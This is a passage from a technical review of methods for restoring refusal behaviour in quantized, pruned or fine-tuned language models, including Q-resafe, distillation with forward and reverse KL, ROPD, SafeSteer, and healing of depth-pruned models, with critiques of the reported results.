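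Rounding also interferes with training. A tiny change in a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Lee and colleagues solve this with a straight-through estimator, which rounds the weights when the model runs but ignores the rounding when computing gradients. The Q-resafe algorithm needs something similar, but its description omits this step.

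### What the masks contribute

After one pass through UltraChat's harmless conversations, the patched Llama had an ASR of 1.8% at 4 bits and 1.6% at 8 bits. Gemma-7B-Instruct had an ASR of 10.1% and 9.8%, compared with 9.2% for the original. Chen and colleagues then varied the share of weights that the patch could change in the 4-bit Llama.

| Share of weights updated | ASR | GPU hours | MT-Bench score (1 to 10) |
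| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 42.2% | none | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

In the table, changing more weights restores more refusals, with little gain beyond 60%. Chen and colleagues take the jump to 42.2% in the top row as evidence that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial, but that row has a share of 0%, so it describes the unpatched model. No other share gives a lower ASR than 100%, which involves no selection. To show that the score picks the right weights, the researchers would have to compare the top 20% with a random 20%, and they did not run that control.

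The masks were also meant to protect the model's general quality by leaving most weights unchanged, but the MT-Bench score rises with every increase in the share of weights updated. The remaining benefit is shorter training time, which falls from 2.1 GPU hours to 1.2. That reduction needs an explanation, because the algorithm as written computes the gradient for every entry of A and B before discarding the masked ones.

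### SFT, DPO and Q-resafe on the same models

Another experiment compares Q-resafe with two simpler repairs. Chen and colleagues trained 4-bit Llama models, made with QLoRA and LLM-QAT, for two passes through the Alpaca instruction data. Both models had been fine-tuned as well as quantized, so the experiment involves a mixture of damage from both.

| Repair | ASR, QLoRA model | GPU hours | ASR, LLM-QAT model | GPU hours |
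| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 26.9% | 3.4 | 12.4% | 8.4 |
| DPO | 2.4% | 3.8 | 1.5% | 9.6 |
| Q-resafe | 2.4% | 1.2 | 1.6% | 1.2 |

Without a repair, QLoRA and LLM-QAT models fine-tuned on UltraChat had ASRs of about 42% and 17%. SFT lowered these rates only modestly. DPO restored almost all of the safety both models had lost, and Q-resafe matched it. This is the best evidence that the preference pairs account for most of the repair.

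DPO's use of a rejected answer plausibly explains why it outperformed SFT. SFT makes the preferred answer more likely and affects the damaged model's own answer only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to 1. DPO trains directly against what the damaged model currently writes. However, Chen and colleagues don't specify whether SFT used the original model's answers or the ones that came with Alpaca. If it used Alpaca's, SFT and DPO differed in their preferred answers as well as their loss. The researchers also don't report searching for a good SFT learning rate. DPO clearly did better under their settings, but that doesn't show that SFT can't repair a quantized model.

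The cause of the time saving is also unclear. Removing the masks in the earlier experiment raised Q-resafe's time to only 2.1 hours, far less than the 9.6 hours DPO took on the LLM-QAT model. The plain DPO runs may have trained many more parameters, or the two experiments may have used different amounts of data.

### Details that don't fit together

The size of the patch is uncertain because Chen and colleagues give the adapter's rank as 2048 in the main text and 128 in the appendix. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, an adapter of rank 128 has 2 × 4096 × 128 = 1,048,576 parameters, about 6% as many as the matrix. At rank 2048, it has 16,777,216, the same number as the matrix, so training the adapter would involve as many parameters as training the matrix directly. The rank can also affect the strength of the patch, because standard LoRA software multiplies the update by α/r, where r is the rank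 and α is a constant. With the appendix's α of 256, the multiplier would be 2 at rank 128 and 0.125 at rank 2048.

The training data are uncertain too. The results table for the masks lists UltraChat, while the appendix lists a cleaned version of Alpaca and describes it as including both harmful and harmless interactions. The appendix also mentions two GPT-based models that played a user and an assistant to generate training pairs. That may only describe how UltraChat's creators wrote its conversations. But if GPT models wrote some of the preferred answers, the patch didn't learn only from the original Llama. This would help explain why the patched Llama scored 7.14 on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, when the original scored 6.65. A model that learns to imitate the original should not normally outscore it.

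The tests with harmful training data are hard to interpret for a similar reason. After training on 100 harmful examples, the 4-bit Llama had an ASR of 14.1% with Q-resafe and more than 80% with each baseline. But Q-resafe, as described, gets its preferred answers from the original model, which refuses almost every AdvBench request. The data that was harmful for the baselines would then train the Q-resafe model to refuse the same kind of request that the test uses. If so, 14.1% is surprisingly high, given that harmless chat data led to 1.8%. Q-resafe may instead have started from models that had already learned the harmful answers, which would make this a real repair, but Chen and colleagues don't describe the order of training clearly enough to tell.

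### The AWQ version trains nothing

Q-resafe uses a different method for AWQ. Chen and colleagues describe two versions on their project page, one with fine-tuning and one without, and the AWQ tests use the one without. This version finds high-scoring weights in the original model, keeps them at 16 bits and quantizes the rest. It uses no preference pairs and doesn't teach the model to refuse.

If the default share of 60% applies here, the "4-bit" model uses

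0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

on average, which is more than an ordinary 8-bit model needs. The model would have to keep less than a third of its weights at 16 bits to be smaller than an 8-bit copy. Averaged over the six decoding settings in the test, the ASR was 24.6% for the original Llama, 36.4% for 4-bit AWQ and 25.0% for the mixed version. That is a good result, but a model that keeps most of its original weights ought to behave much like the original. The 8-bit mixed version even had a lower ASR than the original in all six settings, by up to 4.4 points. Since it had no safety training, the difference is more likely to come from noise or the test setup than from a real gain in safety.

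Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, criticize Q-resafe for requiring additional curated data and for working only with mixed precision. The mixed-precision objection fits the AWQ version but doesn't seem to apply to the trained patch, which is supposed to return to low precision. The need for curated data is also doubtful if ordinary chat prompts are really enough.

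### Missing checks

Chen and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They tested usefulness with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, neither of which focuses on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model. The 4-bit patched Llama's win rate was 69.7%, against 71.4% for the original, so it can't have been refusing everything. But it could still have refused many more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

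The researchers rescored the quantized models with the HarmBench classifier, which judges whether an answer is harmful, and got almost the same attack success rates as before. They report no such check for the patched models, whose main score seems to depend on matching stock phrases.

There also seems to be no independent replication of Q-resafe. Chen and colleagues promise to release the models they evaluated, and working code could settle the questions about the rank and the masks. But later researchers have mostly cited the method without rerunning it. Kaya lists it among the studies that disagree about the damage, but tests no patches. Wee and colleagues compare their own method with six others, not including Q-resafe. So far, the 1.8% figure comes from one group's work on one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

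### How could harmless prompts restore refusal?

One possible reason that training on ordinary questions makes a quantized model refuse dangerous ones is that it undoes the damage from quantization in general. Quantization changes the weights, which also affects the model's answers to harmless questions. Learning to answer those questions like the original model could then move the weights back in ways that also affect refusal. Kaya's experiments offer some support, since halving the rounding error roughly halved the change in compliance. But Kaya shrank the whole error evenly, whereas a patch trained on chat would mainly correct the errors that affect chat.

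Wee and colleagues adjusted a model before quantization so that its token probabilities would stay close to those of the aligned original and away from those of the base model, using only 128 passages from Wikipedia. With both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B adjusted this way scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, a test of knowledge about safety, compared with 57.5% for the best competing method and 62.6% for the original model. On Llama-2-7B, the method's advantage was only 0.8 points. Harmless text can evidently carry some information about safety training, though SafetyBench doesn't measure refusal.

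Q-resafe may also look good partly because fine-tuning on UltraChat made the competing models less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) attributes the damage from harmless training data to many small weight changes that add up in a dangerous direction. According to *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, quantized models are more vulnerable to this effect than full-precision ones. Training on answers from a model that still refuses harmful requests might cause less of this drift. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step itself to repair safety that a model lost in earlier fine-tuning.

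Q-resafe must do more than avoid harm. In the mask test, the unpatched model had an ASR of 42.2% and an MT-Bench score of 6.4, almost exactly the same as QLoRA. Q-resafe therefore probably started from a model that fine-tuning had already damaged, and it removed nearly all of that damage. It also lowered the ASR in three formats that involve no fine-tuning.

A less interesting explanation is that some of the prompts were harmful. A large chat collection is likely to include some requests that the original model refuses, and the researchers say the cleaned Alpaca data does. Those few pairs could have the same effect as ordinary safety training. Finally, the patch might teach general caution. Llama-2-7B-Chat often hedges and declines, and a model that learns this style from thousands of its answers might become quicker to refuse any request.

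These explanations predict different results, and a fairly small experiment could distinguish between them. The experiment should start with a model that has lost refusals through rounding alone, and each version of the patch should use the same training prompts, apart from those a filter removes.

| Change or measurement | What it would reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Remove every prompt that a classifier flags or either model refuses | If the repair disappears, hidden safety examples caused it |
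| Swap the preferred and rejected answers | If the model refuses even less than before, the difference between the two models carries information about refusal |
| Use SFT on the original model's answers | If SFT works as well, the rejected answers are unnecessary |
| Compare refusals with the original's, prompt by prompt, on harmful requests and the safe prompts of XSTest | If the patched model refuses more safe prompts than the original does, it has learned general caution |

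The last row needs no extra training. Counting the standard patch, the others require four training runs. At 2.1 GPU hours each without masks, they would take less than nine hours on a single GPU.

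## Can the original model teach the compressed one to refuse again?

The original model is a convenient teacher because it still refuses harmful requests and differs from the compressed model only by the compression. Both models split text into the same tokens, so a developer can compare their probabilities token by token, which is usually impossible with unrelated models. After quantization, the weights are also nearly the same, so the compressed model should have little to learn beyond what it lost.

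None of the experiments that measured refusal repaired a compressed model, though. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) repaired models that harmful fine-tuning had damaged, and the other experiments used undamaged models.

### Whose text the student learns from

The simplest option is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the compressed model on answers that the original model wrote, which is how Dhoka and colleagues repair pruned models. A developer can read these answers before training and discard any that comply with a harmful request.

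The student can instead match the teacher's probabilities on fixed text. Both models read the same prompt and answer, and the loss compares their predictions for every next token. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, used this method to teach an uncompressed base model to refuse while it learned a user's task. Ordinary SFT on safety and task data had made the two goals interfere. In at least 35% of the gradient comparisons, the two kinds of data produced gradients that pointed in opposing directions. They expected a teacher's probabilities to cause less conflict than single written answers. Less conflict would also help a compressed model that has lost other abilities as well as refusal.

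A student trained on fixed text never practices on its own mistakes. If a compressed model opens with "Sure", it has to continue from words that the teacher's refusals never contain. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answer and the teacher supply its probabilities at each position. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) describes the benefit as removing a mismatch between training and use.

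The benefit for refusal may be smaller than it sounds. An original model with the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues described would often assign a high probability to the next harmful token after a compliant opening. It can teach the student to start a refusal but is less able to teach it to recover once it has begun to comply.

On-policy distillation also needs more memory. With fixed text, a developer can run the original model once and store its predictions. Storing probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each position in 1,500 200-token answers takes about 90 MB, for 15 million probabilities at six bytes each. On-policy training has to keep the original model available throughout, which takes 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits.

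### Two ways to measure the error

The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. It has two directions. If p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p_S(v) the student's, then

forward KL = Σ p_T(v) ln[p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ p_S(v) ln[p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

where the sums run over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that an answer to a harmful request can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance. The teacher gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.4. Then

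forward KL = 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.6) = 0.73 − 0.18 = 0.55

reverse KL = 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.1) = −0.32 + 1.08 = 0.75.

The teacher assigns high probability to the refusal and low probability to the compliant opening, while the student does the opposite. Most of the forward loss therefore comes from the refusal, and most of the reverse loss comes from the compliant opening.

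Training depends on how strongly each loss pushes the student's score for the refusal up or down. Strauss and colleagues derive this push for both forward and reverse KL. For forward KL, it is p_T − p_S, here 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. For reverse KL, it is p_S × [ln(p_T / p_S) + reverse KL], here 0.4 × (0.81 + 0.75) = 0.62. The table repeats the calculation for other students with the same teacher.

| Student's probability of refusing | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward push | Reverse push |
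| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.50 | +0.62 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 | 2.22 | +0.89 | +0.07 |
| 0.001 | 5.89 | 2.29 | +0.90 | +0.01 |

The choice between forward and reverse KL divergence hardly matters if the student still refuses fairly often. But reverse KL gives a student that almost never refuses very little push toward refusing, because the push is proportional to the student's own probability of refusing. Forward KL also corrects a student that refuses too much about four times as strongly as reverse KL does.

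Strauss and colleagues prove that reverse KL can be much slower than forward KL to raise the probability of an unlikely token. The guarantee is weak for real models, because with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens the minimum number of steps grows only as about (1/p)^0.08, where p is the token's starting probability. Their experiments are more persuasive. In one, they trained a student to complete 480 short programs with functions released after the student was. On programs where the student initially gave the function's first token a probability of at most 0.001, forward KL and an equal mixture of the two directions quickly matched the teacher, while reverse KL was much slower. On math problems that the students could already sometimes solve, reverse KL did as well or better, and its advantage grew with the size of the teacher.

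A mildly damaged compressed model probably resembles the math students. If compression has removed nearly all of a model's refusals, forward KL or the mixture looks like the safer choice.

Both directions also copy the teacher's flaws. A student that matched this teacher perfectly would still open one answer in ten with compliance.

### Two teachers for a fine-tuned model

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models, each on a useful task mixed with 1,500 harmful examples, so that each learned its task but lost most of its refusals. Their method, Routing-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD), then trains a student that starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. On harmful prompts, the student learns to match the probabilities of the aligned original, which still refuses. On task prompts, it matches those of the fine-tuned model, because the original never learned the task.

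The loss is forward KL over the teacher's 50 most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped into one. Despite the name, the published algorithm trains only on stored text, not on student-generated text.

The task in the main test was turning questions into SQL database queries. Qwen2.5-32B judged the answers to 700 harmful prompts that weren't in the training data. The table shows the results when the attack, the repair and the test all used the model's normal chat template. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the share of correct queries.

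| Repair | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 1.7% / 0% | 9.3% / 0% | 2.4% / 0% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 62.1% / 61.1% | 61.6% / 69.6% | 63.3% / 69.3% |
| ROPD | 2.4% / 62.6% | 7.9% / 69.6% | 5.3% / 68.9% |
| SSRD (corrects activations) | 3.1% / 58.2% | 12.1% / 67.1% | 5.3% / 66.1% |
| RESTA (adds a "safety vector" to the weights) | 6.3% / 60.0% | 14.9% / 69.4% | 5.6% / 68.6% |
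| Soft-SFT (weights some tokens more heavily) | 6.3% / 35.8% | 30.3% / 64.2% | 28.7% / 63.4% |
| Rollback (moves some weights back) | 30.9% / 58.8% | 13.3% / 68.5% | 5.4% / 67.6% |

ROPD restored nearly all the lost refusals and preserved the model's task performance. Its lead over the best alternatives was small here, and almost zero on Gemma. The lead grew when the defender repaired the model in a plain template, without knowing that the attacker had used the chat template. When tested in that plain template, the repaired Llama had an attack success rate of 28.3% with ROPD and between 28.9% and 53.1% with the other methods. ROPD also preserved far more of the model's SQL skill than any of them.

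The Llama repair took two passes through 1,250 task examples and 250 harmful ones, which lasted about 15 minutes and resulted in an ASR of 2.4%. With 256 examples of each kind, the ASR was 17.6%. The number of harmful examples was almost the same, so the improvement must have come from the extra task examples, the extra updates or chance. Chance is a real possibility, because the ASR rose to 9.3% with 2,500 task and 750 harmful examples, then fell to 1.8% with 5,000 and 1,500.

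Guo and colleagues then took the Llama they had repaired in the chat template and tested it in the plain one. Its ASR rose from 2.4% to 19.7%, close to the undamaged original's 18.6% in the plain template. They present the rise as a limit on all such repairs, but the student had recovered almost all of its teacher's safety in that template, and the remaining failures were mostly the teacher's own.

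A compressed model normally wouldn't need two teachers, since the original has both the refusals and the other abilities, but it would still need harmless training examples. When the researchers removed the task teacher and its data from the Llama repair, the attack success rate under the chat template was 1.9% instead of 2.4%, but SQL accuracy fell from 61.7% to 53.6%. They didn't measure how often the student refused ordinary harmless requests, so the task scores are the only sign that it had not become overcautious.

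### A teacher that refuses everything

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger teacher from the student itself. It takes the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues discovered and adds it to the student's activations at every token. The resulting teacher refuses nearly everything, including 97% to 100% of the 805 harmless AlpacaEval instructions, and one steered model declined to explain how to clean a showerhead. Such a teacher is useless as an assistant, but unlike an ordinary aligned model, it keeps pushing toward refusal even after a response has begun to comply.

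The compressed model (the student) learns from the original (the teacher) only on harmful prompts. Li and colleagues used 100 of them, in one pass with batches of four, which makes 25 updates if each batch produces one. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and a reverse KL loss moves its output distribution closer to the teacher's. Finding the refusal direction takes another 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts.

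The loss covers only 50 tokens of the vocabulary, to avoid disturbing the model's other abilities. The steered model writes the first few tokens of several refusals to each of the 160 harmless prompts. At each position, the 200 tokens whose probability the steering raised most each get one vote, and the loss uses the 50 with the most votes. These include "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful".

The four students were already aligned, and neither compression nor fine-tuning had damaged them. The ASR in the table is an average over seven sets of harmful prompts. The last two columns show refusals of the AlpacaEval instructions, counted by matching phrases.

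| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Harmless refusals before | Harmless refusals after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

The Qwen models improved clearly, but their refusals of harmless instructions rose from 18 to 32 for one model and from 11 to 22 for the other, out of 805. The Llama models hardly changed on either measure, perhaps because their learning rate was ten times lower. Most of the five competing methods trained on the whole dataset that SafeSteer's 100 prompts came from. BFPO, a preference method, did better than SafeSteer on Llama-3-8B, with an ASR of 2.5%. DPO on an equal mix of safety and helpfulness pairs made the same model much worse, raising its ASR to 15.8%.

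Average scores for knowledge, math, coding and following instructions fell by less than one point when the models always output their most likely token. With random sampling, Llama-3.2-3B's average fell by 4.5 points, and its score on one set of math problems dropped from 35.4% to 23.8%. The method can evidently reduce these abilities more than the main results suggest.

The results also depend on the choice of the 50 tokens. When the researchers selected them from answers written by the unsteered Llama-3-8B, most were line breaks. Training on those tokens raised the attack success rate (ASR) on one benchmark from 1% to 75%.

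The loss as Li and colleagues write it also sums over selected tokens only, so it is smallest when the student gives them about 37% (1/e) of the teacher's probability, rather than when the two models agree, as a full divergence would be. In the earlier example, if the refusal opening is among the 50 tokens and the compliant one isn't, training would push the student's probability of refusing from 0.4 down toward 0.33. The measured ASR fell anyway, so either the code differs from the formula or this harm was outweighed by gains at positions where refusal words were still very unlikely. Adding one term for all the remaining tokens combined, as ROPD does, would make the loss a proper divergence.

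### Why the loss should compare tokens, not whole answers

On-policy training can compare the original and compressed models at each token or add up their disagreement over the whole answer. Strauss and colleagues found that adding up the disagreement can teach a model to refuse almost everything.

The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B. The student trained on 5,967 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, about half harmful and half harmless, for 376 updates of 64 prompts each. Each prompt included an instruction to refuse if the model considered the request unsafe. Neither model had compression damage, but the student initially refused more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones than the teacher, as a badly compressed model might.

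With the whole-answer loss, the student came to refuse nearly all the harmless requests, although the teacher refused only 17.5% of them. With the token-by-token losses (forward KL, reverse KL and a blend called the Jensen-Shannon divergence), both of its refusal rates moved toward the teacher's. The same difference appeared in a smaller and a larger Gemma 3 model. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering delayed the collapse into refusing harmless requests but didn't prevent it. Some students refused even after concluding in their reasoning that the request was safe.

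The cause is that refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models agree on nearly every word after the opening. A helpful answer is long and leaves many places to disagree. Strauss and colleagues show that the whole-answer loss acts as if the teacher's probability for each opening were multiplied by e^−d, where d is the expected disagreement over the rest of the answer. Suppose the teacher refuses a harmless request with probability 0.1 and answers it with probability 0.9. If d is 1 for the refusal and 5 for a 200-token answer (only 0.025 per token), the products are

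0.1 × e^−1 = 0.037 and 0.9 × e^−5 = 0.006,

so the student learns from a teacher that in effect refuses 86% of the time.

A quantized model differs less from its original than a small model does from a much larger one, so the bias should be weaker. But small differences in output still add up over a long answer, and the token-by-token loss avoids the problem entirely.

### When distillation weakens refusal

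Distillation can also remove refusals if its training data contains no safety examples. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small aligned models on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. Each student learned half from the dataset's answers and half from the probabilities of a larger model in the same family, using rank-8 adapters and forward KL. The students were undamaged at the start, so the experiment measures harm from distillation and doesn't test repair.

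The researchers formatted the training text either as plain text or with the chat template, then tested every model with the chat template. The table shows the ASR on SORRY-Bench and on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

| Student | Test | Before | After plain-text training | After chat-template training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
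| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The chat template caused the larger loss in every row. It also changed the models' internals more. The cosine similarity between Gemma's refusal direction before and after training was 0.53 with the chat template and 0.99 with plain text.

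Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage, but their follow-up results don't fit that conclusion well. Most of the damage disappeared when the teacher and student used different templates, whichever had the chat template. Llama's ASR on HarmBench was then 11.4% or 13.4%, compared with 29.8% when both used plain text and 39.8% when both used the chat template. Whether the templates match seems to matter more, perhaps because the student learns less overall from a teacher that receives differently formatted text.

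The teacher may not have caused all of this damage. SFT on the Dolly answers alone, with the chat template, raised the SORRY-Bench ASR to 53.2% for Gemma and 41.7% for Qwen, slightly more than distillation did. On HarmBench, though, distillation did clearly more damage than SFT to Llama (39.8% against 22.5%) and Gemma (19.6% against 13.3%). A compressed model that learns only from its original, without a dataset's answers, should be less likely to drift, because it already resembles the original and the original refuses. Q-resafe's apparent success with harmless chat prompts is consistent with this, but none of these experiments tested it.

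Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling in plain text and deploying with the chat template, but that would probably be a mistake for a repair. When Guo and colleagues repaired Llama with 1,500 examples in plain text, its ASR under the chat template was still 35.6%, compared with 2.4% after a repair in the chat template. Training seems to have its strongest effect, good or bad, in the template it uses. A chat-template test also misses some of the damage from plain-text distillation. Without the template, the ASR of the Gemma student trained that way rose from 19.9% to 41.0% on SORRY-Bench. A patch should therefore use the template that users will encounter, and its test should include at least one other.

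### Distilling through the rounding

None of these experiments had to account for rounding in the student's weights. Quantization-aware distillation does so by using quantization-aware training with the original model as the teacher. The developer keeps a higher-precision copy of the student's weights and rounds it each time the model runs. The loss compares the rounded model's probabilities with the original's, and a straight-through estimator passes the gradient back to the higher-precision copy. At the end, the developer discards that copy and keeps the rounded weights, so no later rounding step can undo the repair.

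This takes much more memory than training an adapter. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two extra numbers for every weight it trains, which comes to 56 GB for 7 billion weights at 32 bits. A developer without that much memory can train a separate adapter instead.

Lee and colleagues distilled an original model's token probabilities into a 4-bit copy. Their preference training worked better than distillation, but they graded only chat quality. The ranking could be different for refusal, because much of the error may be in the first few tokens, where the original's probabilities show exactly how far the copy has moved.

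## What changes when the model was pruned?

Pruning removes parts of a model, whereas quantization keeps them all but alters each slightly. Repairing a pruned model therefore means either restoring the missing parts or training the remaining ones to work without them. Pruning also tends to damage much more than refusal. When Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the sixteen blocks of Llama-3.2-1B, the model's score for function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to other software) fell to 0%. If such a model refuses fewer harmful requests, the developer first has to check whether it can still answer anything sensibly.

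### When broken text looks safe or unsafe

Pruning seems to damage the ability to follow instructions early. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B by removing attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and parts of the layers that process each token. With 30% removed, the model's score on instructions that a program can check fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly.

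Many of the failures were repetitive text rather than real answers. Salim and colleagues sorted pruned Llama models' answers to school math problems into correct, wrong but coherent, and degenerate. They called an answer degenerate if a file compressor could shrink it below 30% of its original size, or if one three-word sequence made up more than half of it. Degenerate answers rose from 0.3% in the original model to 27% with half the structures removed. The share was 51% when the calibration data were passages from books and 10% when they were math problems.

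The researchers didn't test refusal, but a model that gets stuck repeating itself on a math problem probably also does so on some harmful requests. As with the quantized models that wrote gibberish, a phrase search or classifier can then misclassify broken text as compliance. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) studied models damaged by fine-tuning, not compression. After training on multiple-choice questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard rated many of those letters unsafe.

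A coherent answer without a refusal can also be harmless. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers pruned models specifically to stop them from producing harmful content. The pruned models often kept the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but left out the useful details. When asked for a poem praising the Holocaust, one wrote a condemnation instead. A search for refusal phrases would probably miss that kind of refusal.

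### Healing four depth-pruned models

Dhoka and colleagues did the most detailed study of refusal after depth pruning and healing, testing four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. Pruning reduced the refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 66–97%, depending on the model, to 29–51%. The table shows their balanced score, which averages refusal of unsafe prompts with compliance on harmless ones. The scores after pruning and healing are calculated from the published retention figures.

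| Model | Blocks removed | Original | Pruned | Healed with 1M tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The pruned models kept 75% to 85% of their original scores, which makes the damage look mild. But refusing everything, or nothing, already scores 0.5, so only the part above 0.5 reflects any ability to tell the prompts apart. For Qwen, the share of that part that survived pruning is

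(0.584 − 0.5) / (0.73 − 0.5) = 0.37.

The share ranged from 0.29 to 0.64 across the four models. The scores aren't a fair comparison between models, because the researchers chose each cut to leave abilities damaged but still measurable. Removing four blocks from Llama instead of two left five of the six tracked abilities no better than chance.

The researchers chose which blocks to remove using 126 calibration examples, 21 of them from the safety data, but the pruned model still lost refusals. A block that changes its input very little on average can evidently still matter for refusal.

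To heal the pruned model, the researchers prepared six pools of up to 1,000 examples each, covering structured output, function calling, instruction following, math, safety and general instructions. The safety pool combined harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with ordinary instructions. The unpruned model wrote all the answers. The researchers discarded answers with invalid JSON or wrong math results, but they describe no similar filter for the safety pool, so if the unpruned model complied with a harmful request, its answer may have become training data.

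They also compared three choices of which weights to train: low-rank adapters on every block, the same adapters only on blocks next to a gap, or all the weights of the last three blocks. With the same data, training the last three blocks worked about as well as adapters on every block for Llama, but on the other three models it kept 5 to 18 percentage points less of the original performance, averaged over the six abilities. This may be because the earlier blocks stay fixed, including those that now receive unfamiliar inputs. The average covers much more than refusal, so the best choice for a patch aimed only at safety could be different.

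### Two Qwen models with almost the same score

The original Qwen refused 97% of the unsafe prompts but also 51% of the harmless ones. One healed version, trained without any safety data, refused 50% and 6%. Their balanced scores are

original: (0.97 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.73

healed: (0.50 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.72.

On 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts, the original model handled 146 correctly and the healed model 144. But the original answered only 3 of the unsafe prompts, while the healed model answered 50. The balanced score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts answering an unsafe prompt and refusing a harmless one as equally bad. A developer could reasonably prefer either model, but this score is a poor basis for choosing between them.

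The healed version without safety data came from a planner that Dhoka and colleagues were testing. The planner ran 21 short trial heals and used the results to divide one million tokens among the six pools. The trials used another 3.48 million tokens, so the researchers also ran a heal that divided the full 4.48 million equally among the pools. A third rule gave each pool a share in proportion to how much pruning had damaged the ability it was meant to restore.

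The next table shows the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, then on harmless ones. Most of the rates on unsafe prompts are calculated from the balanced score and the rate on harmless prompts, so they are accurate to about two points.

| Division of the healing tokens | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares, 1M | 89% / 16% | 99% / 59% | 75% / 21% | 79% / 16% |
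| Equal shares, 4.48M | 84% / 14% | 98% / 52% | 67% / 23% | 83% / 16% |
| In proportion to damage, 1M | 80% / 15% | 68% / 9% | 73% / 19% | 75% / 12% |
| Chosen by the planner, 1M | 66% / 9% | 50% / 6% | 76% / 19% | 80% / 15% |

Splitting the training budget equally among the data pools gave Qwen about 167,000 tokens of safety data, and the healed model picked up its teacher's tendency to refuse harmless prompts. Splitting the budget according to the damage from pruning probably gave Qwen far less safety data, because pruning had hurt its other abilities more than its balanced safety score. The test results suggest that the safety pool received about 5% of the budget, or around 46,000 tokens. The model healed with this split refused 68% of unsafe prompts and 9% of harmless ones, for a balanced score of 0.80, the best of any Qwen version. More safety data seems to have made Qwen refuse more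 prompts of both kinds, although the amounts of other data changed too.

Healing also restored most of Qwen's ability to treat unsafe and harmless prompts differently, even without safety data. In the original model, refusal rates on the two kinds of prompts were 46 percentage points apart. Pruning reduced the gap to about 17 points, and healing without safety examples brought it back to 44. The ability may have returned because the remaining blocks still detected harm after pruning but could no longer turn that into a sensible answer. Safety data seems to have mattered mostly for how readily the model refused.

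Increasing training from 1 million to 4.48 million tokens improved math in all four models, but Llama and SmolLM2 then refused fewer unsafe prompts, and only OLMo refused clearly more. The Llama row for the planner needs some caution because it comes from training the last three blocks, while the other rows come from training adapters on every block.

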